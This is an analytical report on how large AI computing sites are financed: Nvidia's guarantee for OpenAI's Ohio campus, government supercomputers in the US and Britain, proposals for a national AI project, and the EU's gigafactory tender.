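Most of the $145 billion reduction came from covering less of the campus. At the rate discussed in July, a guarantee for 4.25 of the 8 IT-GW would have come to about $133 billion, so the smaller scope accounts for about $117 billion of the cut. Nvidia could reverse much of the cut by exercising its option to support the remaining capacity.

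The guarantee's terms also narrowed. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, considers this more important than the lower cap because Nvidia now backs the value of the buildings instead of OpenAI's rent. This distinction is useful but overstated, since Nvidia states in its filing that the guarantee covers defined portions of OpenAI's lease and power payments.

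Investors had worried about the original plan. Alan Howard of the research firm Omdia said Nvidia had been "sticking their neck out a bit too far" (quoted in Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*). Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, reportedly pushed for the cut.

In November Kress said that OpenAI gets the guarantee only once the financing, land, power and purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). If the project stalls before then, Nvidia owes nothing. Kress said this clarified the existing terms. The August filing had already tied each guarantee to the start of a lease, which is a stricter condition.

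Construction lenders therefore take a risk that Nvidia mostly does not cover. The published form of the contract mentions a termination payment that seems to apply before a building is ready, but Nvidia has redacted the amount and the conditions. SoftBank may have given the lenders its own promise, though neither company has announced one.

### If OpenAI stopped paying in year five

If OpenAI stopped paying in 2033, during the fifth year of the first lease, all nine guaranteed phases would be open, assuming construction had gone to plan. Nvidia's contract shows much of what would happen next.

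If OpenAI missed a lease payment, SB Energy would first notify OpenAI and Nvidia. Nvidia could pay on OpenAI's behalf to keep the lease in force, but would not have to. SB Energy would use OpenAI's security deposit and any reserve set aside for loan payments to cover its immediate costs.

SB Energy would formally call on Nvidia's guarantee if OpenAI became insolvent, or if OpenAI still did not pay and SB Energy intended to end the lease. Nvidia would have time to check the claim and would pay some of the running costs while it did. SB Energy could not end the lease until Nvidia had chosen what to do.

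Nvidia would have five options. It could take over the lease or name another company to do so, have SB Energy look for a new tenant, have SB Energy put the buildings up for sale, or let the lease end. It could also postpone the decision for up to a year while paying certain costs. The contract gives Nvidia more choice than the fixed order Dina describes, in which SB Energy must try to find a tenant and then a buyer before Nvidia pays. Nvidia may still end up following that order.

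Nvidia would then pay the shortfall. It has redacted the formula, so the following figures are only illustrative. They assume that the guaranteed value has fallen from $105 billion to $85 billion, and that SB Energy owes its lenders $70 billion and sells the buildings.

| Sale price | Nvidia pays | Lenders' loss without the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| $70bn | $15bn | None |
| $50bn | $35bn | $20bn |
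| $20bn | $65bn | $50bn |

In each case the sale and Nvidia's payment together bring in $85 billion. The lenders are repaid in full, and SB Energy keeps $15 billion. The real formula may be less generous to SB Energy. But the contract defines a rate of return on the landlord's own investment, which suggests the guarantee may protect more than the debt. If the lenders were owed more than the guaranteed amount, they could still lose money.

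SB Energy would also have to pursue OpenAI's parent company, which guarantees the lease, and claim on any insurance. Any money it recovered would reduce the amount Nvidia had to pay. OpenAI has also agreed to repay Nvidia, according to Dina, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were bankrupt.

Whoever financed the chips would try to recover them or lease them to the next tenant. If Nvidia had lent the money for them, it could lose on the chips as well as the buildings. The contract lets Nvidia remove any equipment it owns from the site, so it may be planning to own some of the chips there.

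Japan's lenders depend on electricity sales. The Energy Department says the project will pay for new plants and lines even if it does not use the power, and Nvidia covers some of the power payments. It is unclear how much of this money would reach the Japanese-funded plants. Japan might lose nothing if a new tenant moved in quickly, but otherwise the plants would have to sell their power to the grid, probably at a lower price.

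In the earlier example, Japan was due $3.3 billion in the first full year. If the plants had only $3 billion to distribute, Japan would receive half of that, $1.5 billion, and be $1.8 billion short. If the shortfalls continued, Japan Invest 3 might default on its loans. NEXI would then pay the private banks what its insurance covers, and JBIC would bear the loss on its own loans and its stake in the company. JBIC has not said how the loans are secured.

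The US government has not promised to repay any of these lenders. It would lose rent on the federal land and part of its share of the plants' proceeds, but in the example it would still receive $1.5 billion that year without having invested any cash. As general partner it would also have a say in what happened to the investment.

But if Portsmouth failed, the government would find it hard to refuse to help. It is the landlord for part of the campus, it runs the company that holds Japan's investment, and its commerce secretary helped choose the tenant. Japan, Ohio and the lenders would also put pressure on officials, which could strengthen the implicit guarantee that Senator Warren warned about.

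### Nvidia's guarantee and a federal one

The guarantee that OpenAI's Sarah Friar described in November 2025 would have covered loans for chips. Nvidia's guarantee covers buildings and power infrastructure, which last much longer. Lenders can confidently value land, buildings and grid connections over 30 years, according to Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center*. They worry about the tenant, and Nvidia has taken on most of that risk. A federal guarantee on chips would have exposed taxpayers to both the tenant risk and the chips' rapid loss of value.

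Nvidia also has more to gain than a government would. Its gross margin is about 75 percent, so one generation of equipment for the first 4.25 IT-GW would earn it a gross profit of at least $110 billion. If there is a 20 percent chance that OpenAI defaults, and a default would cost Nvidia 40 percent of the $105 billion, the expected loss is $8.4 billion. OpenAI would probably have bought many of the same chips for other sites, but even if only a tenth of the sales depended on the guarantee, the gross profit from them would exceed the expected loss. The US government would have to justify such a loss through fees or wider benefits to the country.

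A supplier may also be better than the government at limiting its losses. Nvidia knows which companies want more computing and could offer them the site. It must also approve changes to the lease, so OpenAI and SB Energy cannot change the terms to its disadvantage without its consent. The Energy Department's loan office could write similar conditions into a contract but would have more trouble finding a new tenant for several gigawatts of computing.

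A federal guarantee would be safer for the lenders than Nvidia's, though. If demand for AI collapsed, OpenAI might default just as Nvidia's own sales were falling. In July 2026 Nvidia held about $57 billion in cash and marketable debt securities, little more than half the maximum it could owe at Portsmouth. It made $64.9 billion in profit in its third quarter alone, but lenders need the guarantee to hold for 20 years. The US government could pay even in a crash, but taxpayers would then face the bill at the worst time.

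### Doubts about size and schedule

The gas plants are the most uncertain part of the project. *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (Gearino, 2026) found that analysts saw more risk than promise in them. According to Japanese official papers, JBIC approved its first loan before the documents for a full environmental review were available. In a form attached to JBIC's *Interim Environmental Examination Report* (2026), which appears to date from February, the developer wrote that the exact positions of the turbines were undecided and that it had not prepared its environmental permit applications. Forster reports that SB Energy has since applied to Ohio's environmental regulator for permission to fill some streams and wetlands during construction.

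The Energy Department says the project has already secured equipment with long delivery times, including high-voltage gear. The high-voltage gear helps with the transmission lines, but the department did not mention gas turbines. In May, JBIC reported only that some Japanese companies were interested in supplying generating equipment.

Building in phases reduces the danger, because the first 800 MW can open without the new plants and SB Energy could stop at a smaller campus if demand or the supply of turbines fell short. The department also says SB Energy will make spare power available to the grid. That would give the plants some income if the data centres were late, though probably less than Japan needs for its full instalments.

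The schedule may already have slipped. In March the Energy Department spoke of about four years of construction and in August OpenAI spoke of six, though they may have been describing different amounts of work. OpenAI also warned that development depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing.

SB Energy broke ground in March and planned to start construction on the private land in October. In mid-November, Technopolis News described the data centre as under construction, but none of it was open by early December 2026. Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Nvidia expects the first phase at Portsmouth to be finished in the fiscal year ending in January 2029.

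## Supercomputers owned by governments and proposals for a national frontier cluster

At Portsmouth, private companies will own the data centres. Governments also build AI supercomputers for their own laboratories, though on a much smaller scale. The largest one now planned in the United States would have about a fifth of the power of the largest private site, and in the summer of 2026 its host was still looking for investors. Some researchers and officials have proposed that a government build a frontier cluster, but no government has adopted such a plan.

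### The systems announced in October 2025

The US Energy Department has run supercomputers for decades, mostly to simulate physics and nuclear weapons. One of the largest, Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, has 63,744 Intel GPUs and draws about 39 MW. In October 2025 the department announced four more machines, with AI as a main use. AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) would supply Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge, and Nvidia and Oracle would build Solstice and Equinox at Argonne. The table also lists the two main British systems.

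| System | Processors | Power | Cost and who pays | Main users | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 200 MW | No official figure; public and private | Researchers and the partner companies | Planned |
| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | About 20 MW (estimate) | No official figure; public and private | Researchers and the partner companies | Apparently late |
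| Lux, Oak Ridge | Over 4,000 AMD MI355X | 6–10 MW (estimate) | $1bn together with Discovery; public and private | Genesis Mission projects and the partner companies | Open since November 2026 |
| Discovery, Oak Ridge | AMD MI430, number not announced | Not announced | See Lux | Researchers | Due to open in 2029 |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | About 5 MW | £225m; the state | Researchers, start-ups, public bodies | Open since July 2025 |
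| National supercomputer, Edinburgh | Not in the 2025 announcement | Not in the 2025 announcement | Up to £750m; the state | Researchers | Planned for 2027 |

Solstice is the only American system in the table large enough to compare with a private frontier site. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. govt* gives Solstice's planned power as 200 MW, or 2 kW per chip. The estimate for Equinox uses the same ratio. The department did not announce a price or delivery date for Solstice, according to E&E News' *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer*. At Epoch AI's price of about $30 billion per GW of total power, Solstice would cost about $6 billion.

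Equinox was due in the first half of 2026, but around the middle of that year Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both machines as "in the planning stages". *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reports that Lux opened on 20 November and was the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to do so. Equinox had therefore probably missed its date by more than four months.

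Lux took about 13 months from announcement to opening, which is quick for a government laboratory. AMD had originally planned to deploy it in early 2026. It debuted at 14th on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Genesis Mission* and the laboratory's page on Lux. The Top500 ranks machines by a test of the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulation, and many companies never enter their AI clusters. A high rank is therefore weak evidence of how a machine compares with the leading AI clusters.

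Discovery will take much longer. According to The Star's *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025), it is due to be delivered in 2028 and start operating in 2029. If the record for computing capacity at one site keeps doubling every seven months, it will be more than 40 times higher at the start of 2029 than when the department announced Discovery.

The department is also ordering computers for Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In July, NNSA (2026) presented plans for two, Mission and Vision, which HPE will build with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Mission is for classified weapons work, and Vision is for unclassified science and AI research.

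### Computing time in exchange for hardware

Governments usually buy supercomputers through a competition and own the machines. Under the model announced in October 2025, companies supply the machines and the capital, an Energy Department laboratory provides the building, power connection and staff, and the department and the companies share the computing time. The arrangement gives companies access to a site with electricity when such sites are scarce.

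Epoch AI's cost model gives an idea of a fair exchange. A system with 100 MW of IT power costs about $620 million a year for servers and network, $140 million for the building and utility works, and $90 million to run. If the company pays for the hardware and the laboratory pays for everything else, the laboratory covers 27 percent of the cost. If they split the computing time equally, the laboratory would get $425 million worth of computing a year for about $230 million. The company would be subsidising science by $195 million a year, unless it could sell its half for well above cost or valued the publicity and the relationship with the government.

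If demand collapsed, the company would lose most of what it had spent on chips, while the state would keep a building with a good power connection. The state's main risk is that the company removes the machines or declines to replace them when they age. A contract could prevent either, but the department has not published the terms for Lux or Solstice.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright called Lux the first example of the new partnerships and said Discovery came through a competitive procurement, IT Brief UK reports. Bloomberg Government's *AMD’s AI Chips to Power Supercomputers at Energy Department Lab* (2025) puts the combined public and private investment in the two supercomputers at $1 billion. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025) mentions the department's investment in Lux, so the government is paying for part of it too. Without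 a separate price for each supercomputer or details of how computing time is divided, outsiders cannot judge whether the government got a good deal.

In November 2026, Arena Physica, a private company that builds AI models of electromagnetic fields, announced that it would train its next model on Lux with AMD, according to EconoTimes' *Arena Physica Plans Heaviside Training on AMD-Powered Lux* (2026). The company did not disclose how much computing time it would receive or whether that time would come out of AMD's share.

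Argonne now wants private investors to pay for most of a larger machine. In July 2026 it asked companies and universities how to build, finance and run a "National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center of Innovation" at the scale of 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia would be the anchor partner (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). The centre is probably a new form of Solstice, since the size, site and chip supplier match, though Smith does not mention Oracle.

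Argonne estimates that the first phase of its AI supercomputing centre will need at least $6 billion of private money within 18 months, and hopes to largely avoid using taxpayers' money. Other organisations could co-fund the centre or reserve capacity in it, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026). One that reserved a large share for several years would be an anchor customer.

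It is hard to see who that customer would be. According to Epoch AI's figures, a 200 MW site costs $1.2–1.4 billion a year to own and run, more than the 2024 budget of the Energy Department's whole programme for scientific computing research (about $1 billion). Universities and hospitals could pay for part of the centre as a consortium, one of the options Argonne raised. Otherwise, investors would need commercial tenants, which would leave less computing for science. Argonne does not appear to have named any investors besides Nvidia since replies closed on 21 August.

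### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, and the order compares it to the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department leads the mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). The department and its laboratories must connect their supercomputers, AI systems and quantum computers into one platform for researchers (GovCIO, *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model*, 2026). The order did not create a project to train a frontier model.

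The Genesis Mission depends on Congress, the Department of Energy's existing budget and companies for money. In July 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) put its funding at $5 billion. If the department spent all of that on AI computing, it would get about 130 MW of IT power at Epoch AI's price, an eighth of New Carlisle's. Spending on research grants, software and laboratory equipment would reduce that figure.

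Companies including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have contributed $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Credits let scientists use a company's computers for free but give the state no capacity it can keep. They may also cost the company much less than their face value if the machines would otherwise be idle. Nvidia separately announced $1 billion for American research over five years, including hardware at national laboratories, according to Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race*. The two sums may overlap.

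By October 2026 the Genesis Mission had selected 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). If they shared Lux equally, each would have about 14 GPUs. That could greatly help a team of chemists or fusion researchers, but dividing Lux among so many projects makes it part of a public compute programme rather than a machine for frontier training.

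Scientists have worried about both access and money. CASC (2026), a coalition of academic computing centres, told Argonne that "the onramp is the infrastructure", meaning that even an excellent machine will serve the country badly if getting time on it is slow or confusing. Zhang writes that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes reports that his office was diverting research funds to it.

### Britain's two machines

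Britain built its main AI supercomputer entirely with public money. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, cost £225 million (about $300 million) and opened fully in July 2025. Each of its 5,448 GH200 units combines a general-purpose processor with a GPU roughly as powerful as an H100. The government gives computing time to researchers, start-ups and public bodies, including the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Isambard-AI draws about 5 MW, or half a percent of New Carlisle's IT power.

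In 2023 the Conservative government chose Edinburgh for an £800 million supercomputer. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 cancelled it within a month, saying its predecessor had never budgeted the money. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building to house it. In June 2025 the same government promised up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, which it planned to open in 2027.

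That sum, about $1 billion, would buy 26 MW of AI computing at Epoch AI's price. But the machine must also run climate models, engineering simulations and other work that needs high-precision arithmetic. If it fails or comes late, taxpayers bear the whole loss.

In January 2025 the British government also promised to expand its public computing for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030. If the record doubled every seven months, it would grow about 380-fold over five years, and Britain would fall further behind the frontier even if it kept its promise. Its researchers would still have far more computing than before.

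### The gap with private clusters

The New Carlisle site has at least five times Solstice's planned power and more than 100 times what Lux probably draws. It uses Amazon's own chips, so Colossus 2, which uses Nvidia's, is better for comparing the number of processors. At Solstice's planned 2 kilowatts per chip, the 946 MW of IT power at Colossus 2 would supply more than 470,000 Blackwells, and Solstice would have about a fifth as many.

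Argonne expects its new centre to be the world's largest AI computing resource for science, engineering and medicine. It may well be right, because the companies with larger clusters use them mainly for commercial models.

### Calls for a Manhattan Project

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of frontier AI. He expected officials in Washington to become gravely concerned around 2026 or 2027, as they realised that AI would decide military power and that China was competing for it. He expected some form of government project to follow by 2027 or 2028. He did not think it had to be a state laboratory, and suggested that the companies might work for the government much as defence contractors do.

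Maxwell Tabarrok accepted most of these premises in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* (2024), including that AI would be essential to military competition. But he did not think a state takeover followed. Electricity, aircraft and the internet also became vital to armed forces, and private companies still developed much of the technology and sold it to governments. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that those industries had no single step that a government could easily control. Uranium enrichment was such a step for the atomic bomb, and the commenter thought huge training clusters might be one for AI.

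The date given in the forecast has not yet arrived. So far events fit Tabarrok's view better, since private companies own the frontier clusters and the government has helped with land, energy loans and laboratory contracts. But Aschenbrenner expected the change to come suddenly, after a long period in which little seemed to happen, so the evidence up to 2026 cannot settle which view is right.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally made a similar proposal in November 2024. Its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people (Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*). The commission suggested long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and priority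 for AI supplies under defence law. The proposal was therefore closer to an advance purchase than to state ownership. Congress has not created the programme.

### A CERN for AI

European proposals usually take CERN as their model instead. CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of European states founded in 1954 and still fund together. No member could easily afford its accelerators alone, and supporters think the same is true of frontier AI. They also like that CERN is open, unlike a secret weapons project.

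CERN has a budget of roughly $1.5 billion a year, which would buy about 40 MW of AI computing. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a frontier AI version of CERN that would need about €30–35 billion over its first three years. One IT-GW costs close to that amount, not counting researchers' pay.

In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a European AI research council modelled on CERN. In February 2025 she compared a different plan to CERN, the EU's AI gigafactories, which are large computing sites with public and private owners. In November 2025 the Commission began RAISE, a €107 million pilot to bring together computing, data and researchers for AI in science. If all that money went on computing, it would buy about 3 MW of capacity. European states have not founded a joint laboratory to train frontier models.

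A particle accelerator also stays useful for decades, whereas much of a training cluster needs replacing within about five years. Member states would therefore have to agree on another large payment soon after the first, and governments that wanted to leave would have a natural opportunity to do so.

### How large a US project could get

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, estimated what a US national AI project could achieve if the government pooled private computing power and spent at the rate of its largest past projects. They did not recommend such a project or predict that it would happen.

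The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of US economic output in its peak year, equivalent to about $122 billion in 2025. NASA received about 0.8 percent at the height of the Apollo programme, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho took the Apollo share and assumed three years of spending at that rate, $732 billion in all. They then calculated the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Researchers call one such operation a FLOP. The sum is

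0.8 × $244bn × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2×10¹⁰ × 8.64×10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP

The first 0.8 is the share of the budget spent on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with a dollar buying 30 percent more computing each year. An H100 provides 2.2×10¹⁰ operations per second per dollar of its price. A 100-day run lasts 8.64×10⁶ seconds, and the chips achieve 40 percent of their theoretical speed. The final 2 reflects a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed.

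As a check, Berg and Ho also projected Nvidia's sales to American companies. By the end of 2027, these sales would give the country chips equal to 27 million H100s, which they said could perform about 3×10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Under the first method's assumptions, those chips would perform about 1.8×10²⁹ FLOP. Both results are near their headline figure of 2×10²⁹ FLOP. The headline figure is about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 500 times that of Grok 3, the largest training run known when they wrote.

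Berg and Ho estimated that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 GW of power, more than New York City uses on average. They concluded that chips would limit the project before power did, because developers already planned 8.8 GW of new gas plants for 2027. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to claim equipment or electricity from existing plants.

### The estimate against 2026

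The national project's spending no longer looks extraordinary. The four largest US cloud companies expect to invest up to $740 billion in 2026, which is as much as the project would spend in three years.

| | Estimate of July 2025 | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per year | $244bn | Up to $740bn by four companies |
| IT power that $732bn buys | Under 7 GW | About 19 GW at Epoch AI's price |
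| Cost of gas plants, per GW | About $1.1bn | $3.6bn at Portsmouth |
| When the power is ready | End of 2027 | 2032 for the full Portsmouth campus |

The comparison is limited because some of the companies' money goes on warehouses, ordinary cloud servers and sites abroad, and they divide the rest among many data centres and uses. But private investors are clearly willing to spend on the scale of the Apollo programme without a national project.

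The 7.4 GW power estimate looks much too low. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 27 million H100s would need about 38 GW, including cooling. The estimate is enough only if the average chip does five times as much work per watt as an H100. A Blackwell does about 2.5 times the work of an H100, so at Solstice's 2 kilowatts per chip, the same computing capacity would need about 22 GW. Newer chips will reduce this, but the project would have bought many of its chips before they were available. It would probably need well over 10 GW, more than all the gas plants that Berg and Ho counted on for 2027 could supply.

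Gas plants have also turned out to be slow and expensive to build. Berg and Ho thought the power for their cluster might cost $8 billion to install. At Portsmouth's price, 7.4 GW would cost about $27 billion. That is still small compared with $732 billion, so the delay matters more than the cost. A project could split a training run among several sites to use the power already available at each, but it would then have to move huge amounts of data between them.

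A state could still make a large difference by pooling computing power. Berg and Ho estimated that putting the country's AI computing under one organisation would multiply the largest project's share by four or five. If the computing power of the largest single site has followed its trend since June 2025, it was equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s in November 2026. Such a site could perform about 1.1×10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, an eighteenth of the national project's training run.

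The paper lists several other obstacles. A war over Taiwan, where factories make most advanced chips, might both prompt such a project and cut off its supplies. Very large orders would raise prices. Developers also need time for smaller trial runs before a big one, and money does little to shorten them. Since the government did not begin in 2025, the late 2027 date can no longer be met. A project that started in 2027 and followed the same three-year plan would end around 2030.

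### Should a state build one?

The main argument for a state cluster is security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that private laboratories are vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, and that Chinese agents have "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier developers. If AI gives its owner a decisive military advantage, the theft of a model could cancel out the whole investment. A national laboratory already has guards, background checks and experience handling secrets. The public evidence doesn't establish that every developer has been penetrated, but governments would have reason to worry if even one had been.

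State ownership does not guarantee protection against spies, however. Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. The government could also demand better security without owning the cluster, and at much lower cost, by making guarded buildings and staff checks a condition of a land lease, a loan guarantee or a large purchase of computing time.

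Public control is harder to get by contract. A government that owned the cluster could decide what to train, delay a dangerous model or give safety researchers as much computing as they needed. A private owner under pressure from investors may do none of these things. But officials could also abuse this control. A single cluster far ahead of all others would give great power to whichever officials ran it, and secrecy would make it difficult for Congress, courts and journalists to check them. An international laboratory would spread that power among its members but make decisions more slowly.

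Pooling would also end some duplication, since several companies now train similar models at great expense. But competition gives the country several attempts at each problem. If the single project chose the wrong method, nobody else would have the chips to try another.

The record of the laboratory systems suggests that a national cluster might be slow to build. Equinox, with 10,000 chips, had not opened a year after it was announced, whereas xAI built the first Colossus, with 100,000, in just over four months. A change of government delayed the Edinburgh system by a year. A wartime project could move faster. The Manhattan Project built its Oak Ridge site in about two years. It had priority over other users for materials, and it hired private companies to build and run the plants. A modern version would probably need the same emergency powers, and Congress is unlikely to grant them without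 a crisis.

An openly declared race might also bring that crisis closer. Chinese leaders who saw the United States pool its chips for a military advantage would have a strong reason to do the same, and both sides might then take less care over safety. Supporters reply that the race has already begun. That may be true, but a secret military cluster would look much more threatening to Chinese leaders than private companies that sell their models around the world. A CERN-style project with inspectors from several countries would cause less alarm, though it would also be less useful to any one country's military.

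Most of the computing for Berg and Ho's project would come from the private sector rather than add to it, because the project would use about as many chips as Nvidia was expected to sell to American companies. If the government outbid those companies, their projects would shrink. If it took over their clusters, the Constitution would require it to pay fair compensation, and lenders would demand higher interest from any developer whose clusters might be taken next. The four cloud companies' investments in 2026 alone could exceed the project's three-year budget, so the government could not afford to buy them all out even at Apollo's rate of spending.

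## The European Union's AI gigafactories

The European Union wants consortia to build up to seven large AI clusters, called "AI gigafactories", which companies would own. It has offered to buy part of their computing time in advance. By early December 2026 it had not selected any builders. It has firmly committed about €1 billion. At the full size the EU requires, the seven sites together would have slightly less power than New Carlisle has today.

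### From InvestAI to the tender

Ursula von der Leyen launched the InvestAI initiative at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. It aimed to raise up to €200 billion of public and private investment in AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission launched InvestAI Initiative to finance AI gigafactories*. Datacenter Forum reported that this total included a new €20 billion European fund for gigafactories. The Commission planned up to five sites.

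The European Commission counted 77 proposals, covering 60 sites in 16 member states, in response to an informal call for expressions of interest that closed in June 2025. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, said the companies were ready to invest more than €230 billion, but warned that not all the projects would materialise (Newswav's *Most interest in AI gigafactory builds is European, Commission says*). An expression of interest cost little and was not binding. The Commission nevertheless raised the number of planned sites to seven because of the strong response, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*.

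In December 2025 the Commission signed an agreement with the European Investment Bank, a public bank owned by the member states. The bank would help consortia develop projects that lenders would accept, and might lend to them itself. These loans would be on top of the public share of the cost. In a 2025 draft, EuroHPC JU, the EU body that runs the programme, proposed grants of up to 35 percent of the cost of computing equipment. Industry and investors would supply the rest, "with or without" money from the European Investment Bank and national public banks. Some of the money outside the public share could therefore come from public lenders, which would share the loss if a site failed. The size of these loans will not be known until consortia have won contracts and arranged their finance.

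The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) buys supercomputers for the EU and participating countries. In January 2026, EU governments gave it the legal power to support gigafactories through *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the EU, 2026). It had hoped to open the tender in February, but the states first had to agree to buy together, and the tender opened on 30 July.

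### AI factories and JUPITER

Gigafactories are meant to be a step up from the EU's AI factories, which are public centres built around supercomputers. These centres give researchers and companies computing time and technical help. There are 19 in 16 countries, with 13 smaller branches called antennas, and they represent an investment of €2.6 billion, according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026). The LUMI AI Factory in Finland, for example, also involves Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland, and focuses on manufacturing, health and communications (*Summary of the 13 selected EuroHPC AI Factories*). The regulation describes the most advanced AI factories as suited mainly to developing "middle-range" models.

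The most powerful is JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich in western Germany. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) puts its AI capacity at the equivalent of around 24,000 H100s. The regulation requires a gigafactory to have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the largest AI factories. The tender sets the minimum at 75,000 H100-equivalents for a medium-sized site and 100,000 for a large one.

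The unit matters, because a consortium can meet these targets with far fewer new chips. For each number format, from 32-bit down to 4-bit, EuroHPC JU scores a chip as

P = 1 / [ 1 / (I × B / 0.001) + 1 / C ]

where C is the chip's speed in that format, B is the rate at which it reads its memory, and I is a fixed number of operations per byte. A weighted sum of these scores gives the chip's total, and the H100's total of 501.08 counts as one H100-equivalent.

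The formula rates the B200, a Blackwell chip, at about 3.3 H100-equivalents, based on Nvidia's published speeds. This is higher than the 2.5 used earlier for Blackwells, partly because the formula gives credit for 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 does not support. EuroHPC JU has its own list of scores for common chips, and these may differ slightly. A large gigafactory could qualify with roughly 30,000 to 40,000 Blackwells, compared with the 100,000 planned for Solstice at Argonne. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) gives a figure of at least 100,000 "cutting-edge" chips per site, two to three times what the tender requires.

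### How the advance purchase works

The regulation allows the EU to support a gigafactory in two ways. With a capital grant, it would pay for up to 17 percent of the computing equipment and own that part for at least five years. With an advance purchase, it would promise to buy computing time worth up to the same amount. In both cases, one or more participating states must at least match the EU's money, so the public share can reach 34 percent. The consortium pays for everything else, including running costs.

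EuroHPC JU originally planned to let each bidder choose between the grant and the purchase. It also intended to make the two financially equivalent by adding an allowance for the project's cost of capital to the purchase, which would be paid over five years rather than at the start. The final tender offers only the purchase and limits its price to 17 percent of the equipment cost, so it appears to give consortia less than the earlier plan would have.

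The 17 percent applies to chips, storage, networks, racks, their cooling and power equipment, and software, but not to the building or general utilities. The tender has two lots, for medium and large sites, and each site would be built in two phases.

| | Lot 1, medium | Lot 2, large |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size in phase 1 (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum full size (H100-equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
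| Minimum IT power at full size | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money for phase 1, per site | €100m | €200m |
| Further EU money for phase 2, per site | Up to €400m | Up to €800m |
| EU ceiling, per site | €500m | €1bn |

A winning consortium signs a framework contract for six and a half years, along with a first contract to sell computing time. It then has up to 18 months to build phase 1. Once the site passes a technical audit, the EU and the states pay for five years. Under the terms EuroHPC JU presented in June, the consortium can claim payment at the end of each quarter for services delivered. Phase 2 requires new contracts, and the consortium has up to a year to expand the site after the money becomes available.

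The public authorities are buying finished services as well as time on chips. At a large site, 60 percent of their initial time is for running their own software or using ready-made tools to develop models. The other 40 percent is for finished services, such as a hosted model that a ministry can use without AI engineers. At a medium site, the split is even. Under the regulation, the EU's share is free for public bodies, for many research projects, and for small and growing companies that want to innovate.

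### A site with €4 billion of computing equipment

Suppose a consortium wins a place in Lot 2 and plans to spend €4 billion on computing equipment, €1.6 billion of it in phase 1. The EU can contribute at most 17 percent of the €4 billion, or €680 million, which is below the €1 billion ceiling. The EU commits €200 million at the start and might add up to €480 million for phase 2. In this example, the states match both sums exactly. By Epoch AI's figures, the building, land and power connection cost a little under half as much as the computing equipment, so they would add about €1.8 billion here.

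| | Phase 1, firm | Phase 2, conditional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | €1.6bn | €2.4bn | €4.0bn |
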